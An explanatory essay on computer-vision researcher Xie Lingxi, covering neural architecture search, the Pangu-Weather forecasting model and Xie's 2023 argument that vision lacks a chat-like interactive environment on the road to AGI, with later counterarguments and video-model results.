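# Xie Lingxi on Language Models, Computer Vision and the Distance to AGI

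## Who is Xie Lingxi, and what did Xie's research show?

Xie Lingxi (谢凌曦, Lingxi Xie on papers) is a researcher in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video, and has published from the Chinese technology company Huawei since 2019. Xie also writes on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer website, and is known there for doubting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI here means an algorithm that can do any intellectual task a human or animal can do. The weight that doubt deserves depends partly on Xie's research record. Xie has published several papers on designing neural networks automatically, written a sharp critique of that approach, and helped develop a weather model that outperformed the leading European forecast in its developers' tests.

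ML Anthology's *Xie, Lingxi* page lists 87 machine-learning conference papers, from a 2013 paper on telling apart closely related kinds of object to eight papers in 2025. According to the title pages of Xie's papers, Xie was at the Center for Imaging Science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 2017, working with the vision researcher Alan Yuille. By April 2019 Xie had moved to Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory, and by late 2022 to Huawei Cloud in Shenzhen, which is also the affiliation on a July 2023 *Nature* paper.

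Most of the 87 papers tackle ordinary vision problems, such as finding objects, tracing their outlines or picking out organs in medical scans. A few are about language models, including one from 2024 on a method for adapting models that store their numbers at low precision, so Xie has some first-hand experience of language model research. The broader bibliography on dblp's *Lingxi Xie* page also lists the June 2023 paper on AGI in computer vision, which sets out Xie's general argument most fully.

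A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the outputs fit the examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training is training on broad data without a specific task, and fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired tasks. Vision researchers adopted this approach with mixed success. In *From Multi-Modal Pre-Training to Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how pre-trained models of images and text gave a good starting point for many tasks, but their reliance on fine-tuning limited how widely they could be applied. They see systems built on top of an LLM as the way past this limit and as a feasible route towards AGI. Xie's own work on generality began with the structure of the networks.

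### Letting an algorithm choose the network

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layers before it. Until about 2017, people mostly chose the number of layers and the connections between them by hand. In neural architecture search (NAS), an algorithm makes these choices. *Genetic CNN* (Xie and Yuille, 2017) used an algorithm that imitates evolution.

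They divided a network into stages, placed a few numbered nodes in each stage, and allowed connections only from a lower-numbered node to a higher-numbered one. Each possible connection is one bit, 1 for present and 0 for absent, so a stage with K nodes needs K(K−1)/2 bits. In a three-node stage, the string 1-01 means that node 1 feeds node 2, node 1 does not feed node 3, and node 2 feeds node 3, forming a simple chain. Stages of three, four and five nodes need 3 + 6 + 10 = 19 bits in total, which can encode 2¹⁹ = 524,288 networks.

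The search starts with 20 random strings. The program turns each one into a network, trains it from scratch, and scores it on images kept out of training. It then draws the next 20 strings at random, with each string's chance proportional to its lead over the worst scorer, so the worst always drops out and a good one may appear several times. Next, it swaps whole stages between some pairs of strings and flips random bits in others. Xie and Yuille ran 50 such rounds on CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten categories. The whole search took at most 1,020 trainings of about 0.4 hours each, or about 17 days on a single graphics processor (GPU).

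The evolutionary search improved accuracy modestly. The population's average rose from 74.39% to 76.58%, and the best network went from 75.96% to 77.06%. These networks were slimmed down so that the search could finish. A network with every connection switched on, which needs no search, reached 76.84%. The best evolved network was therefore about a fifth of a percentage point more accurate than the most obvious design, with fewer connections to compute. At full width, the two evolved networks had error rates of 7.19% and 7.10% on CIFAR10, against 8.18% for the best network from the random first generation and 3.74% for the best hand-designed network in the comparison, which was much deeper.

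In a more interesting test, Xie and Yuille showed that structures found on CIFAR10 also worked on a larger problem, a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and 1.3 million training pictures. The better structure had an error rate of 27.87%, slightly below the 28.5% of VGGNet-16, the hand-made network on which they had modelled the rest of the design, but well above the 23.0% of the 152-layer ResNet. They acknowledged that filter sizes were fixed within each stage and that the algorithm evolved only the structure, so each candidate's weights had to be trained separately.

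Because early NAS trained each candidate separately, some searches took tens of thousands of GPU-days, according to *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020). To reduce this computation, weight-sharing methods train one large "super-network" that contains all the candidates, then score each candidate using weights from it. If a network has L connections with K options for each, the super-network has L × K pieces to train but contains Kᴸ candidates. With ten connections and seven options for each, that is 70 pieces and more than 282 million candidates.

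A popular version, DARTS (2019, by Liu, Simonyan and Yang), runs all the options on a connection at once as a weighted mixture. It adjusts the mixing weights by the same gradual process that trains the rest of the network, then keeps only the strongest options at the end. DARTS builds its networks out of repeated blocks called cells, and its search space contains about 10¹⁸ designs.

Xie's group produced two well-known refinements of DARTS. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search*, or P-DARTS, addressed a mismatch in depth. DARTS ran its search on a network of 8 cells and then built the final one with 20 cells for CIFAR10 or 14 for ImageNet, but a design that does well in a shallow network may not do well in a deep one. P-DARTS deepens the network during the search. Memory use grows in proportion to depth, so the method approximates the search space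 to limit it. A longer version, *Progressive DARTS* (2019), also describes a limit on the number of "skip" connections, which pass data along unchanged and can otherwise displace operations that process it. The search took about seven hours on one GPU, and Chen and colleagues reported state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

PC-DARTS, from 2020, saves memory by using only part of a layer's channels in the search. It cut the search time on CIFAR10 to 0.1 GPU-days, or about two and a half hours. Three years earlier, evolving a far smaller set of candidates had taken more than two weeks.

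### The optimisation gap

Xie had helped to reduce the computation the search needs. In the 2020 survey, Xie and ten co-authors asked whether scores obtained with so little computation were reliable. They found weight-sharing search unstable, because repeated runs of the same search may return networks of quite different quality. They traced this to what they called the optimisation gap. Training improves the super-network as a whole, but a good super-network does not guarantee good networks inside it.

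The survey gives two strong pieces of evidence. First, researchers ranked candidates by their scores inside the super-network, then trained each one alone and ranked them again. For candidates of similar complexity, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was close to zero. Second, DARTS-style methods end by deleting all but the strongest options. After this deletion and before any retraining, a super-network that had about 90% accuracy on the CIFAR10 training images often fell below 20%, where random guessing among the ten categories would get 10%.

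Xie and colleagues put the problem as noise. Write Eval(α) for the true accuracy of a design α, and ε(α) for the error that borrowed weights introduce. The search can pick the wrong one of two designs whenever

|ε(α₁) − ε(α₂)| > |Eval(α₁) − Eval(α₂)|.

Suppose one network would reach 97.3% accuracy if trained alone and another would reach 97.0%. If sharing weights inflates the weaker network's score by half a point, the search ranks it higher. Good candidates tend to have similar accuracy, so a small error is enough to change which ones rank highest.

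The survey finds several sources for the noise. DARTS relies on a rough approximation when it updates the mixing weights, and even in a toy case the computed direction can differ from the true one by more than 90 degrees, so the update moves the weights the wrong way. Operations that are easy to train, especially skips, take an early lead, and stronger operations that train more slowly may never catch up. Noise also comes from abruptly deleting operations at the end of the search and from differences between the network searched and the network finally built, such as the depth mismatch in P-DARTS. The survey estimates that most methods of this family end in a bad design between 20% and 80% of the time.

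Each source has partial remedies. Researchers can, for instance, keep the mixing weights fixed until the operations have had some training, remove options gradually, or briefly retrain the leading candidates before choosing one. This last method ranges from pure weight sharing, with no retraining, to the slow approach of 2017, with unlimited retraining. Weight sharing makes the search fast but also causes the gap, which Xie and colleagues regard as unavoidable as long as huge numbers of candidates share one set of weights.

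They also criticized the field's results. They wrote that people had explored the two most popular search spaces so thoroughly that simple tricks gave highly competitive scores, yet the results were not significantly better than random search with a reasonable number of tries. One of these tricks was fixing the number of skip connections in each cell. *Progressive DARTS* had restricted skip connections in this way, so the criticism applies to Xie's own work. In July 2020 they wrote that NAS research seemed to have slowed down, and they blamed narrow search spaces and unreliable algorithms.

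The survey still treats weight sharing as the future of NAS and calls for far larger search spaces, with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ designs, compared with at most about 10¹⁷⁰ in the largest at the time. dblp lists further NAS papers with Xie's name up to 2023. The 2023 paper on AGI makes a related objection to computer vision as a whole, that a field can get very good at improving a convenient score that no longer reflects its real aim.

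### Pangu-Weather

In Xie's best-known result, the score and the aim are much closer together. Conventional weather forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics on it, and a ten-day forecast can occupy hundreds of supercomputer nodes for hours. In *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict later weather directly from the weather at a given moment, without solving those equations. They named the system Pangu-Weather.

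The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with the output of a numerical model. ERA5 belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also runs the physics-based forecast that Pangu-Weather had to beat. Bi and colleagues used hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2017, 341,880 in all, and kept 2018 for the main test. Each snapshot covers the globe in steps of a quarter of a degree and has 69 values per grid point: temperature, humidity, two components of wind and geopotential (a measure of height) at 13 pressure levels, plus four values at the surface. The task resembles the pre-training of a language model because the right answers are already in the data, so nobody has to label anything.

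Earlier AI systems had treated the atmosphere as a flat picture. Pangu-Weather makes height a third dimension, so that the network works on a cube of data and can pick up relations between layers of air. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in a variant that vision researchers had developed for images. It cuts the cube into small blocks and computes how strongly each block should draw on its neighbours, by the formula

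SoftMax(QKᵀ/√D + B)V,

where Q, K and V are vectors computed from the blocks, D is their length, and B is a correction for position. In the image version B depends only on how far apart two blocks are. That suits photographs, where a cat is a cat in any corner. It suits the Earth badly, because a map stretches the poles and because wind and temperature depend heavily on latitude and altitude. Bi and colleagues therefore made B depend on absolute latitude and height. This multiplied the number of position values by 527 without adding to the computing cost, and training converged faster.

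The other idea limits how much error builds up over time. To forecast further ahead than its training interval, a network must use its own output as the next input, so every error carries into the following step. In the preprint *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared ways of forecasting seven days ahead. A one-hour model needs 168 steps, and its accuracy fell dramatically. A six-hour model needs 28 and still lost accuracy fast, while a 24-hour model needs only seven and held up much better. They did not go beyond 24 hours because longer jumps are harder to learn. They trained four models, for 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, each of which took about 16 days on 192 GPUs. At each step, they use the longest one that fits in the remaining forecast time.

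Take a forecast 56 hours ahead. The 24-hour model runs twice and reaches hour 48, the six-hour model brings it to hour 54, and the one-hour model runs twice more: 24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 56. That makes five steps, where the one-hour model alone would need 56. (Because each interval divides evenly into the next longer one, taking the largest first always gives the fewest steps.)

On the 2018 data, Pangu-Weather had lower errors than ECMWF's operational forecast for every variable tested, from one hour to seven days ahead. The usual measure is the root-mean-square error for geopotential at 500 hectopascals, roughly the middle of the atmosphere by weight. Five days ahead, this error was 296.7 for Pangu-Weather, 333.7 for the European system and 462.5 for FourCastNet, the best earlier AI system. Pangu-Weather could typically forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead than the European system with the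 same accuracy. It produces a forecast in 1.4 seconds on one GPU, more than 10,000 times faster than the European system.

Results for tropical cyclones were similar. Across 88 named storms in 2018, the model's three-day position forecasts were off by 120 km on average, against 162 km for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, and its five-day forecasts were off by 196 km, against 272 km. Bi and colleagues call this comparison somewhat unfair because their model started from reanalysis, the cleaned-up record, while ECMWF's forecast started from its own operational initial conditions.

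The same reservation applies to the main result, since a working forecast service has to start from observations as they arrive. Pangu-Weather also does not predict rain or snow. Its maps are smoother than the physics model's, because a network trained to minimise error tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, and that risks understating extreme weather. Averaging lowers squared error, so some of the lead over the European system may come from smoothness rather than better modelling of the atmosphere. Under the four-model scheme, the forecast for hour 24 comes from one step and the forecast for hour 23 from six, so neighbouring hours may be inconsistent.

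Bi and colleagues made more modest claims in *Nature* than in the preprint, where they said they had ended the debate over whether AI could surpass conventional forecasting. In *Nature*, they described AI as a complement to physics-based methods or a surrogate for them, and expected the two to be combined.

An outside comparison supports the more careful wording. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, a 2024 paper, tested several systems on 732 forecasts from 2020. It scored ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis, so that they weren't penalised for differences from ERA5. Its baseline was ECMWF's ensemble, a set of many slightly different forecasts, because the ensemble did best at most lead times. That baseline is harder to beat than the single forecast used in the headline comparison of 2023.

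Researchers have since built other AI forecasting models. *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, a review from January 2026, places Pangu-Weather in a series of global systems that includes GraphCast, which beat the European operational forecast on 90% of the targets checked. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper from April 2026, treats it as established that AI models trained on ERA5 outperform ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast on a wide range of scores, with orders of magnitude less computation. It adds that most of these models use network designs from computer vision and build in some knowledge of the atmosphere, as Pangu-Weather did with height.

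## What has Xie said about language models and how close AGI is?

In June 2023 Xie saw language models as a promising route to AGI in text, but saw no clear route in vision. *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) drew that contrast without estimating how many years either field would take. Xie's Zhihu posts on AGI, scaling and research culture were unavailable, so the paper, which has six co-authors, is the best evidence of Xie's views. It is unclear whether Xie has changed position since.

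### Defining AGI by reward

The paper starts from the usual definition of AGI, which takes human and animal abilities as the standard. It then restates this in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. At each step t the system is in some state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The rule that picks the action is called a policy, written π, so that aₜ = π(sₜ). The environment returns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the aim is to find the policy that maximises the total:

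Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ).

The sum of rewards matters because the best action may earn no immediate reward. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question with two equally likely meanings, and a correct answer is worth 1 point. A policy that guesses earns half a point on average. A policy that first asks the user which meaning they meant earns 0 for that step and 1 for the next, so it does better overall.

The formula is not specific to text, images or neural networks. It also describes a chess program, where the state is the board, the action is a move, and the reward comes with a win. Such a program may beat every human player and still be useless at anything else. The "general" in AGI has to come from the range of environments in which the policy does well, which the formula alone does not specify.

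The two definitions also set different standards. A system meets the first if it can do what humans and animals can do, whereas the second defines a maximum reward but no level that counts as enough. People don't take the best possible action in every state, so a system could equal them at every task and still fall short of the maximum. Somebody also has to choose the reward, which is easy for chess and hard for good advice. The formula is useful for describing what AGI would be, but it doesn't work well for measuring how far away AGI is.

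### The verdict on GPT-4

Xie and colleagues were impressed by the breadth of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was then the strongest available. One chat system could handle a wide range of language tasks, and with outside tools such systems could also solve mathematical problems and produce images. In the paper, they treat this unification as real progress towards AGI because one model handles many different tasks and users give it instructions in one way. They wanted the same for computer vision.

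They also listed serious faults, including hallucination, in which a model states false things as fluently as true ones. The training method helps explain this, because pre-training improves a model's predictions of the next piece of text, and a plausible falsehood can be a very likely next piece. In terms of the paper's definition, training maximises a quantity that is only loosely tied to the reward a user cares about, which is a correct answer.

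Another was that GPT-4 had not, in their view, seriously passed the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine. The word "seriously" matters because five minutes with a casual judge is a much easier test than an hour with an expert who knows the mistakes language models tend to make.

The Turing test may also have little to do with AGI as the paper defines it, since fooling a judge is only one reward in one environment. A very capable system would fail if it always admitted to being a machine, while a system that was good at small talk might pass. Tsinghua AIR, an AI research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took the opposite view of the result in an undated document, holding that ChatGPT had passed the test. Even so, it thought that AGI might take another 10 to 20 years. The institute did see movement towards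 AGI, for reasons close to Xie's. Earlier systems, it said, lacked common sense, so developers had to build a separate model for each task.

The third fault was unreliable logic, which Xie and colleagues illustrated with a puzzle. Alex, Ben and Cody are a knight, a knave and a spy, in some order. The knight always tells the truth, the knave always lies, and the spy may do either. Alex says Cody is a knave, Ben says Alex is a knight, and Cody says he is the spy.

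Cody can't be the knight, because a knight who claimed to be the spy would be lying. Ben can't be the knight either, because his statement would then be true, and there would be two knights. So Alex is the knight. Since Alex tells the truth, Cody is the knave, which leaves Ben as the spy. The remaining statements fit: Cody lies about being the spy, and Ben tells the truth, as a spy may.

The 12 May 2023 version of GPT-4 answered that Alex was the knave, Ben the knight and Cody the spy. This fits what Alex and Cody say, since Alex lies about Cody and Cody truthfully calls himself the spy. But Ben, who as the knight should tell the truth, falsely calls Alex a knight. Checking the answer against each statement would have exposed the mistake.

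There are only six ways to assign the three roles, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The example is good evidence that GPT-4 could give a confident answer that it hadn't checked for consistency, but one puzzle isn't enough to estimate how often this happened. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so GPT-4's answer is no longer a fair sample of what they can do.

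### Two other Chinese views

No reply naming Xie was available to read, but other Chinese researchers have addressed the same question. The two discussed here were not responding to Xie.

Wang Jun, a professor at University College London, raised similar doubts two months before Xie's paper. In *UCL汪军呼吁创新:后ChatGPT通用人工智能理论及其应用*, Wang (2023) noted that some reasoning and common sense seemed to appear once models reached a certain size and their training data included computer code. He left open whether these abilities were early signs of higher intelligence or just naive imitation of human behaviour, and whether making already huge models larger could lead to AGI. He urged researchers to do original work as well as copy ChatGPT's success.

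Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is much more confident. According to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he believes the path to AGI has been found. He bases this on next-token prediction (a token is a small unit of data), the training method behind language models. A BAAI paper published in *Nature* in February 2026 applied this method to text, images and video together. Most models that handle all three have separate processing pathways for each. If Huang is right, the method that worked for language extends to vision, the field in which Xie and colleagues had found the path unclear.

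## Why did Xie think computer vision was further from AGI than language?

Xie thought computer vision was further from AGI than language because it had no equivalent of chat. A chat system writes something, gets a response and can try again, whereas most vision systems of 2023 learned from fixed collections of labelled pictures. Images are also more complex than text, but Xie and colleagues wanted a more concrete reason. They started from an obvious symptom, that vision had no single model for its many tasks, and traced it to the way the field trains its models.

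### Many tasks, many models

A user of GPT-4 could ask for a translation, a summary or a piece of code in the same text box. Vision tasks had no such common format. An image classifier returns one label for the whole picture, a detector returns a box around each object, and a segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel, or 307,200 labels for a picture of 640 by 480 pixels. Researchers generally built a separate model for each task. Xie and colleagues reviewed five routes towards the kind of unification they admired in GPT-4.

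Open-world recognition is the attempt to recognize categories that nobody listed in advance. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, turns pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where a photo of a Siamese cat is close to the words "a photo of a Siamese cat". To add a category, the user adds a phrase. This works only for what people can put into words, and it is hard to describe one face well enough to pick it out of a crowd. Many things have no matching description at all. In *Visual General Intelligence*, a 2026 white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu mention how a particular stroller folds and how dough responds to a rolling pin.

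Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, doesn't need a text prompt. The user can click on a spot in an image, and the model outlines whatever is there. It works on a huge variety of objects but doesn't label them, so it can separate a wheel from a car without identifying either.

A third route, generalised visual encoding, puts the answers to different tasks in one format. A box around a dog might become the sequence "120, 80, 310, 400, dog", which a model can produce piece by piece as it would a sentence. A shared format simplifies training, but it does not by itself enable the model to do tasks it was not trained on. Later work has made some progress on this. CVPR Daily, a newspaper for a vision conference, reported that Unified-IO 2, a later system of this kind, did well on video tracking and some other tasks its developers had not targeted.

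Other researchers use a language model to plan a visual task and call a vision program for each step. To count the people wearing hats in a photo, for example, the language model writes a plan to find the people, crop each one, check for a hat, and count. Even with a perfect plan, the language model cannot make up for a detector that misses someone, because it has no access to the pixels. Errors also accumulate across steps. If a plan has four steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works only about 66% of the time.

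Multimodal dialogue came closest to GPT. In this approach, developers connect an image encoder to a language model and train the two to answer questions about pictures. Text works much better for answering "what is this man doing?" than for outlining every leaf on a tree. It is also hard to tell what such a system has learned from images because, as Kataoka and colleagues point out, its visual features, instruction training and reasoning are so entangled that an ability may come from the language model instead.

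Xie and colleagues concluded that computer vision was still far from having a system like GPT that naturally integrates all of the field's tasks. That was a fair description in 2023, and it may still be. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, who is very optimistic about visual AI, writes in Kataoka and colleagues' white paper that no common framework has yet unified vision the way language models unified most of language processing.

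### What chat provides and labelled pictures don't

An environment is a real or simulated world in which a system acts, sees the result and receives a reward. Xie and colleagues' central claim is that chat gave GPT an environment. The state is everything written so far, the action is the next reply, and the result is whatever the user writes back. If the user reports that the code crashed, GPT gets new information and a sign that its last reply was poor. Everything in this environment is text, which is what a language model takes in and produces.

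The visual world is much harder to put inside a training program. Researchers instead sample it by collecting photographs, paying people to label them, and training models to reproduce the labels. A model that learns from a photo of a half-hidden animal cannot change the viewpoint to see more of it. Labelling pictures is thus a proxy task, meaning a narrow, measurable one that stands in for general ability.

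The reward definition of AGI adds up rewards over many steps. Image classification is the special case with only one step (T = 1), so the total is just r(s₁, a₁). Here s₁ is the picture, a₁ is the label the model picks, and r is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward over a dataset is then the share of pictures labeled correctly, which is the accuracy that vision papers report.

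Training a model only on one-step tasks doesn't reward it for learning to move to get a better view, however many pictures it gets. Suppose a robot sees an object that has a 60% chance of being a mug and a 40% chance of being a bowl. With one step, it should answer "mug", for an expected reward of 0.6. With two steps, it could move to where a handle would be visible, for a penalty of 0.1, and then answer correctly for a reward of 1, which makes 0.9 in total. When T = 1, moving can't increase the reward, because the episode ends before the robot can use the better view.

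Xie had already complained about labels two years earlier, on different grounds. In the opinion paper *What Is Considered Complete for Visual Recognition?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that people could never label everything they can recognise. A dataset may label a person in a photo but not the arms, and even if someone adds the arms, a viewer can still pick out hands, fingers, knuckles and fingerprints. The cracks in the road and the leaves on the trees would need labels too. Finer labels are also less reliable, because it is harder to place the borders between small regions and to separate narrow categories.

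In 2021 they proposed compression as the remedy. One network would reduce a picture to as few numbers as possible and another would rebuild the picture from them, so the two would have to learn efficient visual patterns, whether or not those patterns had names. One illustrative design reduces a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 3,072, a factor of 64.

The difficulty was deciding whether the rebuilt picture was good enough. If a network turns a zebra into a horse and leaves the background alone, most pixels are still right but the content is wrong. If it turns an oil painting into a photograph of the same scene, many pixels change a lot but the content stays the same. Xie and colleagues found no standard way to score this and suspected that this problem led to the core difficulty of visual recognition.

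Compression gets around the shortage of labels, but the model still learns from pictures that someone else chose. By 2023 Xie had moved from asking what a model should extract from a picture to asking how it should get its pictures.

### "Proxy is dying"

Proxy tasks had served computer vision well for a decade, and the best example is classifying ImageNet's photographs. Xie and colleagues put accuracy at under 50% before AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning mainstream in the field, and at over 90% by 2023. But new papers were adding only about 0.5 percentage points, often less than implementation tricks could add, which they summed up in the slogan "Proxy is dying".

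Half a percentage point on ImageNet's usual 50,000 test pictures is 250 pictures. If longer training or better settings can gain as much, a reader can't tell whether the paper's idea had any effect. Xie's 2020 survey of neural architecture search had found the same problem on a smaller scale, with simple tricks matching elaborate search methods.

Saturation shows that ImageNet is no longer a good measure of progress, but not that models learned nothing useful from training on labels. Xie's early work carried network structures from small pictures over to ImageNet, which relied on results from one dataset holding up on another. A better reason to distrust the proxy is that a model can score well on it for the wrong reasons. In Kataoka and colleagues' white paper, Geirhos describes classifiers that label any grey, leathery pattern "elephant" and any scene with grass "cow". This problem would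 remain even if ImageNet scores still had room to rise.

Others in the field have since come to a similar view. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes Vincent Sitzmann of MIT as believing that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". He objects that researchers keep tuning models for separate tasks, such as following points through a video or dividing up an image, while world models take on a far more general problem directly. Xie and colleagues had proposed training something very similar to a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, often depending on the action taken.

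### A pipeline built around action

Their proposal has three stages, modelled loosely on how developers build a chat system. Researchers first build environments on the scale of the real world, in which an agent can move around and change things. They then pre-train the agent to predict the frames it will see next, given its actions. Finally, they fine-tune it on instructions so that it carries out tasks for people.

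The middle stage is the counterpart of next-word prediction in language models. If xₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ the action, the agent learns to predict xₜ₊₁ from x₁, …, xₜ and aₜ. As in the training of Pangu-Weather, the correct answers come from the data. Including the action matters because a chair can slide to the right across the view either when the chair moves or when the camera turns left, and a model given the camera's movement can distinguish the two cases.

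Xie and colleagues illustrate the goal with an agent that has to buy a cup of coffee. It needs to find its way along streets without walking into anyone, which requires judging depth and predicting where other people are heading. It has to recognise a café and read the menu. Ordering requires conversation, and a good agent would ask what to get instead if the drink its owner wanted had run out. It then has to pay, pick up the cup and carry it back without spilling. These steps involve several standard vision tasks, including detection, depth estimation and text recognition, but the agent is rewarded only for delivering the coffee.

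The example also shows why pre-training comes before instructions. If the errand takes 20 minutes and the agent makes ten decisions a second, it must take 12,000 actions before it gets a single reward. An untrained agent would almost never reach that reward by chance. Frame prediction gives the agent something to learn from at every step.

Xie and colleagues reported no experiments on this pipeline, so it is still a research plan, and each stage has an unsolved problem. They acknowledge that existing environments saturate, meaning that agents get close to the best possible score and have little left to learn there. A simulated town with one café and a fixed set of customers would saturate as ImageNet did, and would cost more. An environment therefore avoids the proxy problem only if it is varied enough, and they give no measure of how much variety is enough.

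Frame prediction raises the 2021 question of how to score a picture again. If a model predicts a street with every brick in place but leaves out an approaching cyclist, nearly all the pixels are right, but the prediction is useless for crossing the road. Simple versions can also fail outright. Sitzmann told Woods that a transformer predicting the next pixels soon produces images that look like noise, so his group developed a different training method. He also said that rewarding a robot for physical learning is harder than rewarding a program for winning at chess. The fine-tuning stage would have the same problem once the instructions were less clear-cut than buying coffee.

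### How well does the argument hold up?

Some of the paper's claims for vision are too strong. Xie and colleagues treat vision as a superset of language because people read by looking. But recognising text and understanding it are separate skills, and a system can transcribe a photographed contract perfectly without understanding who owes money to whom. In their defence, they are talking about AGI in vision, and a system that could do anything a sighted person can do would have to understand what it read. That is true only by definition, though, and it gives no reason to think that training on scenes and movement would also produce language ability.

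They also present it as common knowledge, without citing a source, that about 85% of what people learn comes through vision. It isn't clear what the figure would measure. A count of raw data from the senses would heavily favour vision, whereas a count of facts learned at school might favour language. People blind from birth grow up with full human intelligence, so vision can't be essential to general intelligence, whatever the percentage. Most demonstrations of legged robots, including backflips, also use no vision and rely on the robot's sense of its own joints, as Deva Ramanan observes in Kataoka and colleagues' white paper. He still argues for vision because it carries far more information about the physical world than the other senses. Xie could answer these objections with the same argument, without relying on the 85% figure.

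Zhuang Liu, in the same paper by Kataoka and colleagues, offers a rival explanation for the gap. Language comes in units that people have already made, such as words and sentences, which compress experience into what somebody thought worth saying. Vision has no comparable units, since pixels are too small to mean anything and networks use square patches for engineering convenience. A model therefore has to discover its own units, and Liu suggests that some forms of visual intelligence could need 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computation and data processing as language pre-training. If Liu is right, vision lagged because it is a bigger task, and it would still be a big task if models had an environment to learn in.

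The two explanations are compatible, though, and action may help with Liu's problem. When an agent pushes a mug across a table, the handle moves with the cup and the table stays behind, which is evidence about what counts as one object. A still photograph gives only hints of this. Yilun Du similarly argues in Kataoka and colleagues' paper that pushing, lifting or opening an object can reveal how it is jointed and how stable it is. Whether that evidence is worth collecting is a practical question that arguments of this kind can't settle.

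Some uses of vision need no action. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply to Sitzmann, lists precise measurement, face filters, virtual reality and the study of animal behaviour. This objection applies only partly to Xie and colleagues, who were looking for a route to AGI, since a tool for measuring machine parts can be excellent without being a step towards AGI. The reply also concedes that many supposedly fundamental vision tasks are turning out to be "fake tasks", which is close to Xie's complaint. Its point about touch is a bigger problem for the pipeline. An agent that learned only to predict frames might find the café but crush the paper cup, because ordinary video lacks the information about contact that fine handling requires.

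The most serious weakness in the paper's argument is its account of GPT. Xie and colleagues concede that the text used to pre-train GPT stays the same whatever the model predicts. By the paper's own standard, pre-training is then a long series of one-step problems, much like labelling pictures, yet it gave GPT most of its knowledge. Interaction came later and on a much smaller scale, when people rated the model's answers and developers trained it on the ratings. The history of GPT therefore suggests that a model can learn a great deal from a fixed collection of data, provided the collection is rich enough.

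Xie's best reply is that the training text was a record of interaction, whereas a photograph labeled "dog" records no action or response. The text is full of questions and answers, arguments and rebuttals, and programs followed by bug reports. A model that learns to continue such text learns how people respond to one another, and its later conversations have the same form as its training data.

This defends the contrast between chat and ImageNet, but it leaves open an alternative that needs no environment. Video also records interaction, showing people opening doors, dropping cups and catching balls, and what happens next. Geirhos argues in Kataoka and colleagues' paper that large models trained to generate video can become general without training for each task. *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* (Bai, 2024) had already described a model that learned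 from a fixed set of images and videos, without language, and could handle many tasks through visual prompts.

To defend the need for an environment, Xie has to show that acting teaches something that watching does not. Du cites a classic experiment in which Held and Hein raised kittens in pairs with closely matched visual input. One kitten's movements controlled what both saw, and only the kittens in control developed normal visually guided behaviour. The result concerns kittens, and moving by sight more than recognising things, so it is better evidence that the agent that fetches coffee needs an environment than that every visual task does.

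## Do vision systems need interactive environments to become general?

Vision systems have become much more general since 2023 without acting in any environment, which counts against the strongest version of Xie's thesis. Systems that control robots are a harder case because they still have to learn how actions change a scene, though they can learn some of this from recordings of people's actions.

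### What models learned by watching

Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model, generates short videos from a picture and a written instruction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could also do visual tasks it had not been trained to do. To test edge detection, they gave it a photograph as the first frame and asked for a video in which the outlines turn black and the objects fade away. They made 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven on which they measured performance.

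Veo 3 usually had ten attempts at each task, and the best one counted. On edge detection it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialist program, and it lost some marks for tracing leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped. On 50 easy photographs, its object outlines overlapped the correct ones by 0.74 on average, which is good but behind a specialist program. It solved 78% of 5×5 mazes, while its predecessor Veo 2 solved 14%.

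Allowing ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 14% per attempt would solve 78% of the mazes, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. Using several attempts also requires picking out the good one, which a program can do for a maze but not for most requests.

Veo 3 failed at some basic tasks. In visual analogies, it handled changes of colour and size but did worse than chance when the object had to be rotated or reflected. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or get a sofa through a small door. Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with a gap of 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts on one symmetry task. A language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and may itself have solved some tasks, such as the Sudokus. Wiedemer and colleagues tested a language model alone on mazes, symmetry and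 robot navigation, and found that it could not reliably solve them from the picture.

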